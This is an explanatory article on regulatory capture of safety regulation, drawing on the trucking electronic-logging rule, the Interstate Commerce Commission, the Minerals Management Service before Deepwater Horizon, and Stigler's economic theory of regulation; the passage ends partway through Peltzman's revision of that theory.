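# Regulatory capture and industry influence over safety regulation

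## Who makes safety rules and how firms can gain from them

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry deliberately steers its regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Scholars have used the idea since the mid-twentieth century to explain why agencies that legislatures create to restrain an industry sometimes end up serving it. The most familiar form is lax enforcement, but a strict rule can also benefit a firm if it hurts the firm's competitors more. Capture is hard to identify in safety regulation because most safety rules address a real hazard.

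Most of the research concerns the United States, where Congress passes statutes and agencies write the detailed rules under them. According to Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, the number of federal agencies grew from 10 in the 1900s, with 15,000 workers, to 117 in 2019, with 1.4 million. Companies take part in writing these rules at nearly every stage, mostly in the open.

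### One rule, from statute to roadside

American truck drivers may drive only a limited number of hours before they must rest. For decades they recorded their hours in paper logbooks, which are easy to falsify. An electronic logging device connects to the engine and records when the truck is moving. In December 2015 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the agency in charge of truck and bus safety, published *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents*, a rule requiring the devices for drivers who had to keep logs.

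A 2012 highway law required the agency to issue some kind of mandate, according to the law firm McGuireWoods in *FMCSA E Logging Rule Challenge* (2015). Firms can first act when a statute is being written, by lobbying legislators over whether to have a rule and over its wording. The American Trucking Associations, a trade body that includes many big fleets, thanked Congress on the day of the announcement. One of its executives said the rule could not have happened without congressional support, according to The Auto Channel's *ATA Pleased by Release of Electronic Logging Device Rule* (2015).

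The next step is "notice and comment". Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments from anyone, and answers the significant ones when it issues the final version. FMCSA published its proposal, also titled *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2014), in March of that year. A useful comment needs facts about costs, equipment and daily operations, which carriers have and the motorists who share the road with them mostly do not. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking traced the industry feedback behind the final rule back five years.

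Under the electronic logging device mandate, drivers on paper logs had two years to switch. Carriers that already used electronic recorders got two more, until December 2019. Bulk Transporter's *Electronic logging device ELD mandate tops list trucking concerns* added that they might keep the old devices even longer if they could upgrade them. The extra time made sense for the public because scrapping working equipment would be wasteful, but it was also worth money to the fleets that had bought early.

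Congress can vote to overturn a finished major rule after receiving a report on it from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. *Department of Transportation, Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* is GAO's report on the 2015 recorder rule. Opponents can also sue. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled for owner-operators (drivers who own their trucks) and threw out an earlier, narrower recorder rule because the agency had not dealt with the risk that carriers would use the devices to harass drivers. The 2015 rule includes measures against harassment. The owner-operators' association also sued over the 2015 rule but lost.

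Many safety regimes also require a licence, registration or test before a product can be sold. The requirement for truck recorders is light, since a manufacturer certifies its own device and FMCSA puts it on a public list. The requirement for infant formula is stricter. A maker has to register a new formula and submit data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it, which the Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, counts among the government-made barriers to entering that market. A firm can press for entry conditions that it already meets, or ask for an exemption.

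The last step is inspection, when a roadside officer reads the driver's log and can order a driver who is over the limit to stop driving. If inspections are rare or penalties small, the rule has little effect, so firms also have reason to lobby over enforcement budgets, fines and guidance to inspectors.

This process can be slow. *Electronic log mandate is finally on the books*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), quotes Adrian Lund, then the institute's head, who recalled that lobbyists, regulators or judges stalled the recorder requirement each time it made progress. Auto insurers, which fund IIHS, also had a financial stake in the outcome because they pay for crashes.

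### The public-interest account

Public-interest theory holds that regulation arises to correct market failures, cases where free exchange produces a bad result that the parties will not fix themselves. Lancieri and Zingales write that most economists held some version of this view for most of the twentieth century, following the British economist Pigou. They list the failures as externalities, monopoly, unequal information, and unsophisticated consumers and investors.

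Three of the four bear directly on risk, and trucking has clear examples of two. One is an externality. A carrier saves money by running a driver longer, but a tired driver endangers people in other cars, who have no contract with the carrier and no say in its schedule. The other is unequal information. A customer shipping goods cannot see whether the driver slept, so a carrier that obeys the limits may lose business to one that cheats and delivers sooner at the same price. The third, lack of sophistication, matters more for consumer goods such as infant formula, where few parents could judge a nutrient table even if they had all the data.

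The theory yields testable predictions. Rules should appear where one of these failures exists and not elsewhere. They should be about as strict as the harm justifies, given their costs. The main gains should go to the people the failure was hurting, and any gain to the industry should be a side effect. If technology or competition removes the problem, the rule should lose support.

According to IIHS, FMCSA forecast that the recorder rule would cover about 3 million drivers and, in an average year, save 26 lives and prevent 562 injuries. The agency also expected the rule to save the trucking industry more than $1 billion a year, mainly on paperwork.

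If recorders save carriers that much, why require them? Many fleets had already bought them voluntarily. The holdouts presumably included carriers too small to save much on paperwork, and carriers that gained more from the looseness of paper logs than they would have saved by switching. A mandate aimed at cheating would reach the second group, as regulation should under public-interest theory. It would also impose a new expense on honest one-truck businesses that compete with the big fleets.

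### Incumbents, entrants and three ways to gain

An incumbent is a firm already established in a market, and an entrant is one trying to come in. A safety rule rarely costs the two the same, since an incumbent may already own the equipment, employ the compliance staff and know the inspectors. Incumbents also differ among themselves. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, most of the trucking industry received the recorder mandate well, but owner-operators did not.

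A risk policy can serve incumbents in three ways.

- It can shut rivals out. If a new infant formula needs registration and data before its first sale, a company with products already on the shelf is safe for a while from one without.
- It can cost rivals more. The owner of a single truck has to choose, install and learn a recording system for that one truck, while a large fleet spreads the same effort over thousands.
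- It can ask too little of everyone. Food Safety Magazine reports that the FDA would need new legislation before it could make formula companies report all positive test results, and not only those for product they have released to the market.

A regulator who suspects that a rule shuts out rivals might loosen it, while one who suspects that it is too weak would tighten it. The complaint that "the industry wrote this rule" is therefore not enough alone to decide which way to change it.

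Firms often do not see these advantages in advance, or do not trust them. In Lancieri and colleagues' collection, the economist Sam Peltzman notes that companies fought consumer protection laws in the Progressive Era, labor laws under the New Deal, and the social regulation of the 1970s. He attributes this opposition to the years a firm spends learning to work under existing arrangements, an investment it loses when they change. Once a new rule is in place, the industry usually takes a prominent role in running it. The American Trucking Associations fits this pattern. It had once opposed mandatory recorders, according to IIHS, but called the day of the final rule historic.

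### The railroads and their commission

The suspicion that industries come to control their regulators developed around the railroads. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) in 1887 to deal with exorbitant and discriminatory freight rates. Five years later, Charles Perkins, president of the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad, was considering seeking the law's repeal. Richard Olney, a prominent corporate lawyer, advised him that the wise course was "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it." Olney wrote that the Commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision of the railroads, that this supervision was almost entirely nominal, and that the Commission would lean further toward the railroads' view as it aged.

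Writers have quoted this letter ever since as proof that the first national regulatory agency was captive from the start. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that it records one interested observer's prediction and provides no direct evidence of how the Commission behaved. An essay in The New York Review of Books presents the letter as a telling document but misdates it to 1894, after Olney had become attorney general, which would make it the private admission of a member of the government. Olney wrote it in December 1892, when he was a lawyer advising a railroad president.

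Olney's forecast was wrong for about 25 years. The evidence comes from *The Marasmus of the ICC* (Huntington, 1952), although Huntington admired Olney's foresight ("marasmus" is a medical term for wasting away). Until the First World War, the Commission's supporters were the farmers and shippers who had pushed for the 1887 law, and its opponents were the railroads and the courts. In 1911 the Commission refused the railroads' first request for a general rate increase, and over the next few years it rejected such requests or granted a small part of them. After the war the farmers and shippers lost influence or interest. The Commission needed political friends to protect its budget and powers, and Huntington argued that it found them in railroad management.

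Huntington tries to measure what the railroads got in return. With 1913 as 100, the Commission held freight rates at about 165 from 1924 to 1929, when wholesale prices had fallen back to about 140. In 1945 the figures were 173.8 and 151.6. Huntington called the gap the price of railroad support. The gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because wholesale prices do not measure the cost of running a railroad, and because Congress had ordered the Commission in 1920 to set rates that would give the industry a fair return on its capital, as Huntington notes in a footnote. By 1950 the gap had closed, with rates at 229.5 and prices at 231.4.

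Huntington's account of truck regulation is harder to explain away. In 1932 the Commission acknowledged that almost nobody was asking it to protect shippers from high trucking charges. The demand for regulation came chiefly from the railroads, which wanted minimum charges, not maximum ones. The Commission endorsed trucking regulation that year, and Congress enacted it in 1935 over the opposition of the main farm organizations and most industrial shippers. Public-interest theory would not lead anyone to expect minimum prices for a competitor when customers are not complaining. Huntington concluded that Congress should end the Commission's independence and split its regulatory work among separate rail, water and highway bodies inside the Department of Commerce.

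Three years later, Bernstein (1955), in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission*, generalized this kind of history into a life cycle of regulatory commissions. In gestation, public anger over some abuse builds until it produces a statute. The young agency is zealous but inexperienced, and faces a well-organized industry. In maturity, the public has moved on, and the agency settles into precedent and routine, dealing every day with the people it regulates. By old age, it mostly protects the industry's existing position, until a scandal or crisis restarts the cycle. None of this requires corruption, because the industry keeps following the agency's work after the public loses interest.

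The stages can vary in length from one agency to another, which makes the scheme hard to refute. Weingast (1978) proposed a model that does not depend on an agency's age, in which producers dominate an agency when its issue stops affecting votes and may lose control when voters care about the issue again. *A Revisionist History of Regulatory Capture* (Novak, 2014) disputes the underlying history. According to Wallach's summary in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Novak argues that the founders of the commissions worried a good deal about corporate influence, and that decisions favoring incumbents could be deliberate and legitimate political choices.

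Six years after the book, Bernstein expressed doubts in *The Regulatory Process* about the claim of industry control. He wrote that people had come to believe it partly through repetition and that in-depth studies were rare. He also thought safety programs might differ from rate regulation because their goal is clearer and regulators and firms more often agree on it: nobody wants to build an unsafe reactor or sell an unsafe vaccine. This seems right for hazards that would ruin the company responsible, but it is less convincing for trucking, where a company can survive a crash that kills people in another car.

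### Why a benefit to industry settles so little

Nearly everyone in the recorder case behaved as both theories would predict. If the rule was meant to stop tired driving, fleets that already complied would welcome it and some of those who relied on paper would object. The same groups would support and oppose it if large fleets wanted to burden small competitors. The forecast that the rule would save 26 lives a year does not show which theory is right, because a rule can save those lives and still contain terms that somebody shaped for private advantage.

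Carpenter and Moss write that showing a rule serves an industry well is "deeply insufficient" to prove capture. The benefit might be a coincidence, a mistake, the result of an agency's gradual drift, or a by-product of a rule that serves the public. They cite the economist Roger Noll's warning that any regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners, and for organizations that represent them, will almost certainly find some. In trucking, such a search would find the big fleets, the recorder manufacturers and the insurers, whatever the reason for the rule.

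## What counts as regulatory capture and what would prove it

If an industry's gain does not prove capture, a definition must require more. Under the definition Carpenter and Moss proposed in 2014, capture occurs when the regulated industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns the law or an agency's application of it away from the public interest and toward the industry's own.

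### The parts of the definition

The public interest is the hardest part to define. Some people measure it by what democratic majorities and their representatives repeatedly choose, others by an economist's count of benefits and costs. Carpenter and Moss leave that choice open and ask for a "defeasible" model, meaning an account definite enough that evidence or argument could show it to be wrong. "Safer roads" is too vague to qualify, but "the recorder mandate serves the public if its reduction in crashes is worth more than the devices cost" is definite enough.

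The word "repeatedly" means that a single decision in a company's favor does not count as capture. An agency that decides hundreds of cases will sometimes side with a company, and in some of those cases the company will be right.

Intent and action mean that the industry, or part of it, knowingly pushed regulation off course. A motive is not enough to prove this. Carpenter and Moss compare the usual evidence to a bitter argument between a father and son a few days before the father's murder. The police would want to talk to the son, but nobody should convict him on the argument alone.

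"Regulated industry" is partly shorthand, because a labor union could also shape a rule to serve its own ends, as could activists who value safety or the environment more than the general public does.

From the definition come three tests. Anyone who alleges capture should offer:

- a defeasible model of the public interest
- evidence that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's
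- evidence of industry action and intent effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

Few cases meet this standard. Carpenter and Moss write that the nearest American example is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, a defunct agency that controlled entry into the airline business. In 1975 Donald Baker, a Justice Department official, told a Senate hearing that the fault lay with the Board's discretion and how the Board had used it, and that regulators in general had used such discretion to favor the firms they regulated. Carpenter and Moss write that even in this case, proof that the industry caused the shift "remains elusive."

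### Strong and weak, entry-barrier and corrosive

Capture is weak when industry influence reduces the net benefit of regulation but the public is still better off than it would be without regulation. It is strong when the public would be better off if the activity were unregulated, or if the policy and the agency were completely replaced.

Suppose a safety rule written without industry pressure would prevent $100 million of harm a year at a cost of $40 million, for a net benefit of $60 million. If firms win exemptions and the rule then prevents only $50 million of harm at a cost of $20 million, the net benefit falls to $30 million, which is weak capture. Now suppose incumbents obtain a licensing requirement instead. It also prevents $50 million of harm and costs $20 million to comply with, but it keeps out more efficient competitors, which costs the economy another $45 million. This is strong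 capture, because the requirement causes a net loss of $15 million a year and the public would gain if the government abolished it.

The grading depends on results, not motives, so a rule that officials adopted purely to please an industry is only weakly captured if the public gains from it on balance.

The licensing example is also a case of entry-barrier capture, in which an industry obtains rules that keep competitors out. Huntington and Bernstein mostly had this kind in mind. In corrosive capture, organized firms instead make a rule or its enforcement weaker than the legislature intended or than would serve the public interest. Carpenter and Moss think most of the plausible allegations of recent decades are of corrosive capture.

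Corrosive capture will rarely leave the public worse off than having no regulation, because a rule with few requirements also costs little. Deregulation would also make little sense as a remedy for an agency that already does too little, which is why the definition of strong capture includes replacing the agency. Including replacement blurs the line between strong and weak capture, since almost any agency compares badly with an ideal substitute.

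Engstrom writes in *Corralling Capture* that a finding of strong capture might justify abolishing whole agencies or limiting what Congress can delegate to them, while weak capture calls for better-designed agencies and adjustments to judicial review. He is very skeptical of reforms that rest on claims of strong capture.

### What can look like capture

Bribery is a crime between individuals, and it may not change policy. An inspector who accepts a fishing trip but reports the same violations as before has broken ethics rules without changing regulation. An industry can also capture an agency without giving anyone an illegal gift or payment.

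Lobbying alone does not prove capture, because it can fail, or succeed because the lobbyist is right. Carpenter (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, warns that few studies linking agency decisions to what industry wanted can rule out innocent explanations, such as officials representing their constituents.

Incompetence and underfunding can produce weak regulation without industry influence. An agency with too few engineers to check oil well designs will miss problems even if its staff distrust the companies. A small budget is evidence of capture only if the industry worked to keep it small.

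A lawful political choice to regulate lightly is the hardest case to distinguish from corrosive capture. Wallach describes research on mine safety by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, who argue that what critics call capture is often "electorally sanctioned pro-business government." Mine regulators become more lenient under Republican presidents and stricter after accidents, which suggests that they follow elected officials and public opinion. If mining companies controlled them, a change of president should matter less. Carpenter and Moss agree that deregulation is less likely to count as capture when voters have endorsed it than when an agency begins it on its own. But their definition also covers the capture of legislatures, so a lenient policy could still result from capture even if Congress approved it.

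### Disputes over the definition

Critics of the definition often start with the public interest. Engstrom points out that a claim of capture depends on what regulation would have looked like without it, which is difficult to determine, and that virtually any policy can be framed as serving the public. Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, complains that the literature has no operational definition of the public interest. Carpenter and Moss accept that nobody can be certain about the common good, but reply that a scholar should state and defend an account of it so that others can argue with it. This is reasonable, but two careful people can then apply the tests to the same agency and disagree because they started from different accounts.

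Shapiro prefers to presume capture when an agency consistently adopts the policies that industry favors, and to make the agency or the firms show that it did the best it could under its mandate. His reason is that most regulatory statutes direct an agency to protect people as far as is reasonable given the costs, while industry usually wants as little stringency as possible. The proposal makes most sense where firms reliably want less regulation. It does not fit truck recorders well, because the large fleets wanted the mandate. If an agency kept siding with such firms, his presumption would make rules suspect even though they made enforcement stricter.

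Another objection is that an industry can influence regulators without planning to. Regulators may come to share its assumptions through identity, status and relationships, which James Kwak calls cultural capture. According to Wallach, Kwak recognizes that this may not meet the definition of capture but considers it pervasive. Carpenter and Moss hold cultural capture to the same standard as any other kind. They count a change in the intellectual climate as capture only if it harmed the public and firms deliberately worked to bring it about for private gain.

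They also concede that requiring proof of intent may lead them to miss real cases, but they believe false accusations are far more common now. Engstrom offers some support, since he finds little solid evidence even for the classic, material version of capture. He also suspects that scholars may have focused too much on rulemaking, which is relatively public. He worries more about individual enforcement actions and decisions not to enforce, which outsiders rarely see. If he is right, a strict standard will miss the most cases in the areas where capture is most likely.

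How much evidence of capture to require should depend on what the evidence is for. A historian who accuses an industry of capturing an agency needs proof, but a legislator doesn't need proof of capture to decide whether inspectors may accept hunting trips from the companies they inspect.

### The Minerals Management Service

In 1982 Interior Secretary James Watt created the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which leased the federal seabed to oil companies, collected royalties from them and regulated their drilling. On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig that BP was leasing in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. About 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped from the Macondo well before engineers capped it in July. Shapiro treats MMS as a clear case of capture. Carrigan (2014), in *Captured by Disaster?*, agrees that MMS looks at first like perhaps the clearest case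 in recent history, but he argues against that conclusion.

In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general found misconduct in the royalty-in-kind program, which took oil and gas from companies in place of cash royalties and sold it on the open market. According to *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan 2012), nine of the 19 employees implicated had accepted meals, parties, trips or golf outings from the industry, and two admitted to brief sexual relationships with industry contacts. One employee appears to have deliberately concealed his involvement in a firm that advised oil companies dealing with the program.

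A later investigation concerned safety inspectors in the Lake Charles district of Louisiana, one of five offices overseeing operations in the Gulf. It began with allegations that they had accepted gifts, including hunting and fishing trips, from production companies, according to the *Report of Investigation* by the Interior Department's Office of Inspector General. Mother Jones' *Porn, Meth, and Oil Company Parties* (2010) quotes the finding that gift-taking in the office was "widespread." One inspector conducted four inspections of a company's platforms in June and July 2008 while negotiating a job with that company. According to the inspector general's summary, reprinted in *government investigation of minerals* (2010), federal prosecutors declined to bring a case, and gift-taking appeared to have fallen drastically.

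Carrigan considers these scandals in light of the agency's structure. Revenue collection was based in Colorado, and offshore regulation mostly in Louisiana. In September 2008, 56 percent of the agency's accounting and budget staff worked in Colorado and 0.4 percent in Louisiana. Among engineers and investigators, 5 percent worked in Colorado and 69 percent in Louisiana. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* describes a seminar in which he argued that the worst behavior occurred largely in the revenue unit, far from the people who regulated drilling. This is a good answer to anyone who uses the royalty scandal to explain the blowout, but it does not cover Lake Charles, where the recipients were safety inspectors.

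Another common explanation was that the agency's duties conflicted. President Obama's national commission on the spill wrote that "from birth, MMS had a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling," as Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reports. Carrigan finds little sign that the revenue unit dominated the safety unit. The two had so much trouble sharing data that revenue staff did not always learn when companies had corrected their production figures. Leasing and safety, however, were in the same unit. Carrigan accepts that this let the agency emphasize development over safety, but he attributes the emphasis to public and political preferences.

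### What Congress, presidents and voters wanted

In *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan counted the subjects of non-budget congressional hearings at which staff of MMS or its successor agencies testified. One hearing could have several subjects.

| Period | Finding oil and gas areas | Leasing | Environment | Regulation | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–1995 | 28 | 25 | 41 | 22 | 24 |
| 1996–2009 | 20 | 14 | 13 | 1 | 20 |
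| 2010 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 13 | 1 |

The only hearing on regulation between 1996 and 2009 dealt mainly with another agency's onshore program. Similarly, from 1986 through 2009, GAO produced 34 reports on the agency's revenue work, compared with seven on offshore management and eight on both.

Congress and the White House also favored drilling. In 1995 Congress waived royalties on many new leases in deep water. In 2006 it gave MMS a year to try to lease 8.3 million acres, nearly 70 percent of which had been off limits. President George W. Bush opened nearly all federal waters to exploration in 2008. President Obama announced a further expansion in 2010, and less than three weeks before the explosion he said, "oil rigs today generally don't cause spills."

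Voters had moved the same way. In an April 1990 Gallup poll, Americans favored putting the environment ahead of economic growth by almost four to one. By early 2010, they favored growth by 15 percentage points.

Funding partly followed these priorities. The Regulatory Review reports Carrigan's finding that appropriations favored revenue collection at the expense of regulation. The number of wells producing in more than 1,000 feet of water rose from 65 in 1985 to 602 in 2009, and MMS had about 60 inspectors in the Gulf when the rig exploded. The blog post *Why Agencies Fail* argues, much as Carrigan does, that the agency was doing what members of Congress from the Gulf region expected when it approved permits quickly.

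### Industry-written standards and permit exemptions

The evidence on drilling standards is less favorable to Carrigan's account. *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011) reprints the national commission's finding that MMS let companies decide many critical aspects of drilling without review. The agency did not require a negative-pressure test, which checks whether a sealed well is leaking. A misreading of that test contributed heavily to the blowout. MMS also had no detailed requirements for testing the cement that keeps a well stable. The commission nonetheless wrote that responsibility was "best not assigned to MMS alone."

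Interior had relied on the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, in developing its own safety standards. Oil Change International's *api is compromised says deepwater report* quotes the commission's complaint that API standards tended toward the "lowest common denominator," which almost every operator could easily reach. The commission also called the industry "an initial impediment" to reforms MMS proposed in the early 1990s. API objected to the commission's broader criticism, saying that a "single incident" should not cast doubt on the whole industry, according to Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks*.

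One reform concerned safety management plans, in which a company identifies the hazards of its operations and says how it will control them. Carrigan traces the idea to joint work by MMS and API in the early 1990s. API published it as a voluntary recommended practice. MMS took the first steps toward a rule in 2006 but had not made the plans mandatory when the rig exploded.

Critics also pointed to BP's permit. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions, but an agency can exempt a class of routine decisions through a "categorical exclusion." MMS applied one to BP's exploration plan. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2010 Oil Spill* notes that the project would probably have received closer review in another area, such as the eastern Gulf. This is weaker evidence of capture than it may seem, because the agency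 had already produced two full environmental impact statements and a shorter assessment that covered the well, and it appears to have followed its normal procedure for the central and western Gulf. That procedure could have been too lenient without being a favor to anyone, so to show capture a critic would need to know who had pressed for it and why.

Some of the failure looks like plain error, because the oil companies had no obvious interest in overestimating blowout preventers, the devices that are supposed to seal a well in an emergency. According to the National Academies, both industry and government trusted these devices to be fail-safe despite numerous warnings about them.

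### Applying the three tests

*A model of the public interest.* An economist's model is easy to supply. Shapiro cites an estimate that the spill cost between $11 billion and $100 billion. If better regulation had cut the yearly chance of such a spill by one percentage point, it would have been worth $110 million to $1 billion a year. After the spill, the Obama administration requested a supplemental budget of $91 million, partly for safety. But the risk was harder to see in 2009. According to Carrigan, offshore operations had spilled about 121,000 barrels in the previous 35 years, compared with more than 430,000 in the ten years before that.

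The answer is less clear on a model based on what majorities want. Voters and Congress plainly wanted more drilling, but that does not mean they wanted less testing of cement, which the polls did not cover. A Congress that holds no hearings on offshore safety may approve of the regulator's approach or may not be paying attention.

The test of *a shift away from the public interest* is probably met on the economist's model, although MMS did not repeal a strict set of deepwater rules. Its rules failed to keep up as companies moved into deeper water. This can still count as corrosive capture, which includes regulation that is weaker than the public interest would recommend. From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, and the commission thought differences in regulation were the most likely explanation.

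*Industry action and intent.* The gifts are the most vivid evidence but among the least useful, because they went mostly to people who sold royalty oil or inspected platforms in one district, and neither job involved writing national drilling standards. API's record is more relevant because it shows the industry working to keep safety practices voluntary, but it is hard to show how much of the result that work caused. In the 1990s, the Clinton administration also encouraged MMS's cooperative approach, as did a 1993 advisory group that included coastal states and environmental organizations as well as oil companies. Carrigan shows that elected officials favored production, but not how far oil companies had persuaded them to. If lobbying explains much of that preference, his evidence fits capture of Congress as well as it fits democratic choice.

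Regulation was inadequate and some officials behaved corruptly, but capture of MMS as a whole is unproven. The strongest case is for the narrower claim of weak, corrosive capture of drilling standards and safety management rules. That claim is plausible, and it would be much stronger with evidence that MMS would have adopted mandatory rules earlier if the industry had not resisted.

The government's most visible response, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar's division of MMS into separate bodies for revenue, leasing and safety, addressed a different problem. Carrigan found that little changed in practice, because the leasing and safety bureaus kept the same New Orleans office and a task force identified 49 points on which they still depended on each other. An October 2010 rule came closer to addressing the narrower charge by finally making safety management plans mandatory, though the practice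 it required was the one API had written.

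## Regulation as something industries buy

Carrigan's work on offshore drilling left open how much oil companies were responsible for Congress's enthusiasm for production. The best-known theory of how an industry wins over elected officials treats regulation as a product that politicians supply and organized groups buy. Stigler wrote in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit.

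George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied whether regulation did what its supporters promised. He and Claire Friedland found no evidence that regulating electric utilities lowered prices for consumers, as Lancieri and colleagues recount. Economists were also finding that regulation raised prices in industries with many small competitors, such as trucking (Baily 1989, *Summary of the Papers*). Stigler wanted to know why governments kept such rules.

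### Why small groups organize

The argument starts from *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) by the economist Mancur Olson. People who share an interest do not automatically act on it, because each of them benefits from a successful campaign whether or not they helped pay for it. Economists call this free riding. A small group with large stakes can overcome free riding more easily than a group of millions, because one big firm may gain enough to fund a campaign alone, and members can see who isn't contributing.

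Stigler's main example was the federal quota on oil imports, which he said cost the country at least $5 billion a year. That was roughly $25 for each of about 200 million people, too little to justify even a day of lobbying. He supposed the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. If 25 companies had split that sum equally, each would have gained $100 million a year.

Voters also have little reason to learn what a rule costs them. Sam Peltzman, Stigler's student and later his colleague, writes in ProMarket that Stigler relied here on Anthony Downs's idea of "rational ignorance": the typical consumer has too little at stake in a regulation to make learning about it worth the effort. Producers have much more at stake, so they make the effort.

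Elections do little to correct this imbalance, because they are infrequent and voters have to choose between whole packages of policies. Stigler argued that a representative who denies favors to ten large industries will face ten well-funded opponents, and cannot stay in office on the support of people who mildly dislike oil quotas, farm subsidies and unnecessary naval shipyards.

He admitted that economists had no satisfactory theory of how groups behave. In an industry with very many members, such as farming, he thought a political party might organize them itself. This is a large exception, because it means having many members can help an industry as well as hinder it.

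### What the state can sell

Governments have one resource that no private citizen shares, the power to coerce. Stigler listed four things an industry might want from it:

- *Money.* Domestic airlines had received $1.5 billion in "air mail" subsidies through 1968, some of them without carrying mail.
- *Control over entry.* By deciding which new banks could have deposit insurance, a federal agency had cut the rate at which banks entered the market by 60 percent.
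- *Power over substitutes and complements.* Butter producers would like the government to suppress margarine and encourage bread. Construction unions had used building codes to oppose materials that saved labor.
- *Price fixing.* A ban on paying interest on checking accounts stopped banks from competing for most depositors.

An industry that gets cash from the government has to share it with every firm that enters to collect it. Oil refiners therefore did better with quotas, which went to the firms already in the business. Stigler hypothesized that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. In the terms used earlier, he was predicting entry-barrier capture. His building-code example shows how a safety rule could help an industry control entry.

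An industry buys regulation with votes and with resources such as campaign contributions, help with fund-raising and jobs for party workers. Stigler also conjectured, without offering data, that so many politicians are lawyers because every business hires lawyers and can therefore reward a legislator by sending work to the legislator's law firm. To reward a legislator who was a doctor, a company would have to offer a bribe.

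Regulation does not give an industry everything a private cartel would choose. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. For example, the smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they used, compared with 3.8 percent for the largest. Official procedures also cause delay, which by one estimate made natural gas sold across state lines 5 to 6 percent more expensive than gas sold within a state. Outsiders can influence decisions too, as when a town stops a railroad from closing an unprofitable line.

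Stigler thought it pointless to criticize regulators for serving their industries. He wrote that economists who denounced the Interstate Commerce Commission for favoring railroads might as well criticize a grocery chain for selling groceries. He argued that reformers would instead have to change who supported the commissioners politically and what the commissioners were rewarded for.

### Truck weights

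Stigler tested the theory on two kinds of state regulation. The first was the limit on how much a truck could weigh. By the early 1930s every state had such limits, and railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks. He used three measurements from each state to predict how heavy a truck it allowed:

- the number of trucks per 1,000 people in the farm population, since farmers wanted to use heavy trucks
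- the average length of a railroad haul, since trucks competed with railroads mainly over short distances
- the share of highways with a high-quality surface, since heavy trucks damage poor roads

He ran the analysis separately for four-wheel and six-wheel trucks. All three measurements were statistically significant and had the expected sign. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers had more trucks, where rail hauls were longer and where roads were better.

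The road result fits public-interest theory at least as well as Stigler's, because a state trying to protect its roads should restrict trucks more when the pavement is weak. Stigler also acknowledged that causation could run the other way, with states building better roads where trucks were more useful.

The result that points to railroad influence is the one for rail hauls, but Carpenter has offered another explanation. Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* summarizes his argument that thinly populated states may have had both longer rail hauls and higher weight limits. Freight has to travel farther to reach scattered customers, and a heavy truck endangers fewer people on an empty road. States that cared only about safety could therefore have produced the same correlation. Stigler did not include population density in his analysis, so his results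 cannot separate the two explanations.

He mentions in passing a detail that is better evidence. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to a 7,000-pound load if it served two or more railroad stations, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Having a station at each end of its route does not make a truck more damaging to the road, but it does mean the truck competes with the railroad. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likewise names railroad pressure and railroad lawsuits as the main causes of state regulation of trucks and buses between 1914 and 1931. California began regulating motor carriers only after the railroads sued its regulatory commission. Railroads therefore quite likely shaped some truck rules, though this evidence does not show how much of the difference between states they caused.

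### Barbers, embalmers and veterinarians

The second test used occupational licensing. Because practicing without a license is a crime, a licensing law lets an occupation keep newcomers out. For each occupation, Stigler tried to predict the year a state first regulated entry. He expected early licensing where the occupation made up a large share of the labor force, which gave it votes, and where more of its members lived in big cities, which made them easier to organize.

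Stigler's results were weak. Nine of the coefficients were significant and had the expected sign, but more than half were not significant, and many of those had the wrong sign. When he pooled the occupations, an occupation's size had no detectable effect, but one based entirely in large cities would get licensing about 12 years earlier than one with no members there. Stigler called the results "not robust" and blamed crude data. For example, he had counted each state's barbers in 1930, although 14 states were already licensing barbers by 1910.

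He made a more specific prediction about veterinarians. Most occupations serve the general public, but veterinarians mostly served livestock farmers, who could organize against higher fees. He therefore expected states with many livestock relative to their rural population to license veterinarians later, and they did. He also compared licensed occupations with unlicensed ones. The licensed ones had higher incomes, and a smaller share of their members worked for businesses, which have reason to resist licensing. In this comparison, however, size and urbanization had no relation to licensing.

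Carrigan and Coglianese point out that customers' need for protection could also explain the main pattern. If licensing protects customers who cannot judge quality, it should come first in cities and in states with many practitioners, where many people buy and sell the service. People in cities are also less likely to know which embalmers do bad work. There is also some tension in Stigler's reasoning. Olson's logic favors small groups, but Stigler expected large occupations to win because they have more votes. The theory could therefore explain the success of an occupation of either size.

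### A politician who needs consumers too

The legal scholar Richard Posner soon objected that regulation often helps some consumers at the industry's expense. Baily notes, for example, that regulators had made railroads keep running passenger trains the companies wanted to drop. *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (Peltzman, 1976) revised the theory to account for this. In Peltzman's model, a politician sets the price that wins the most support from producers and consumers combined. Higher profits gain support from producers, but higher prices lose support from consumers.

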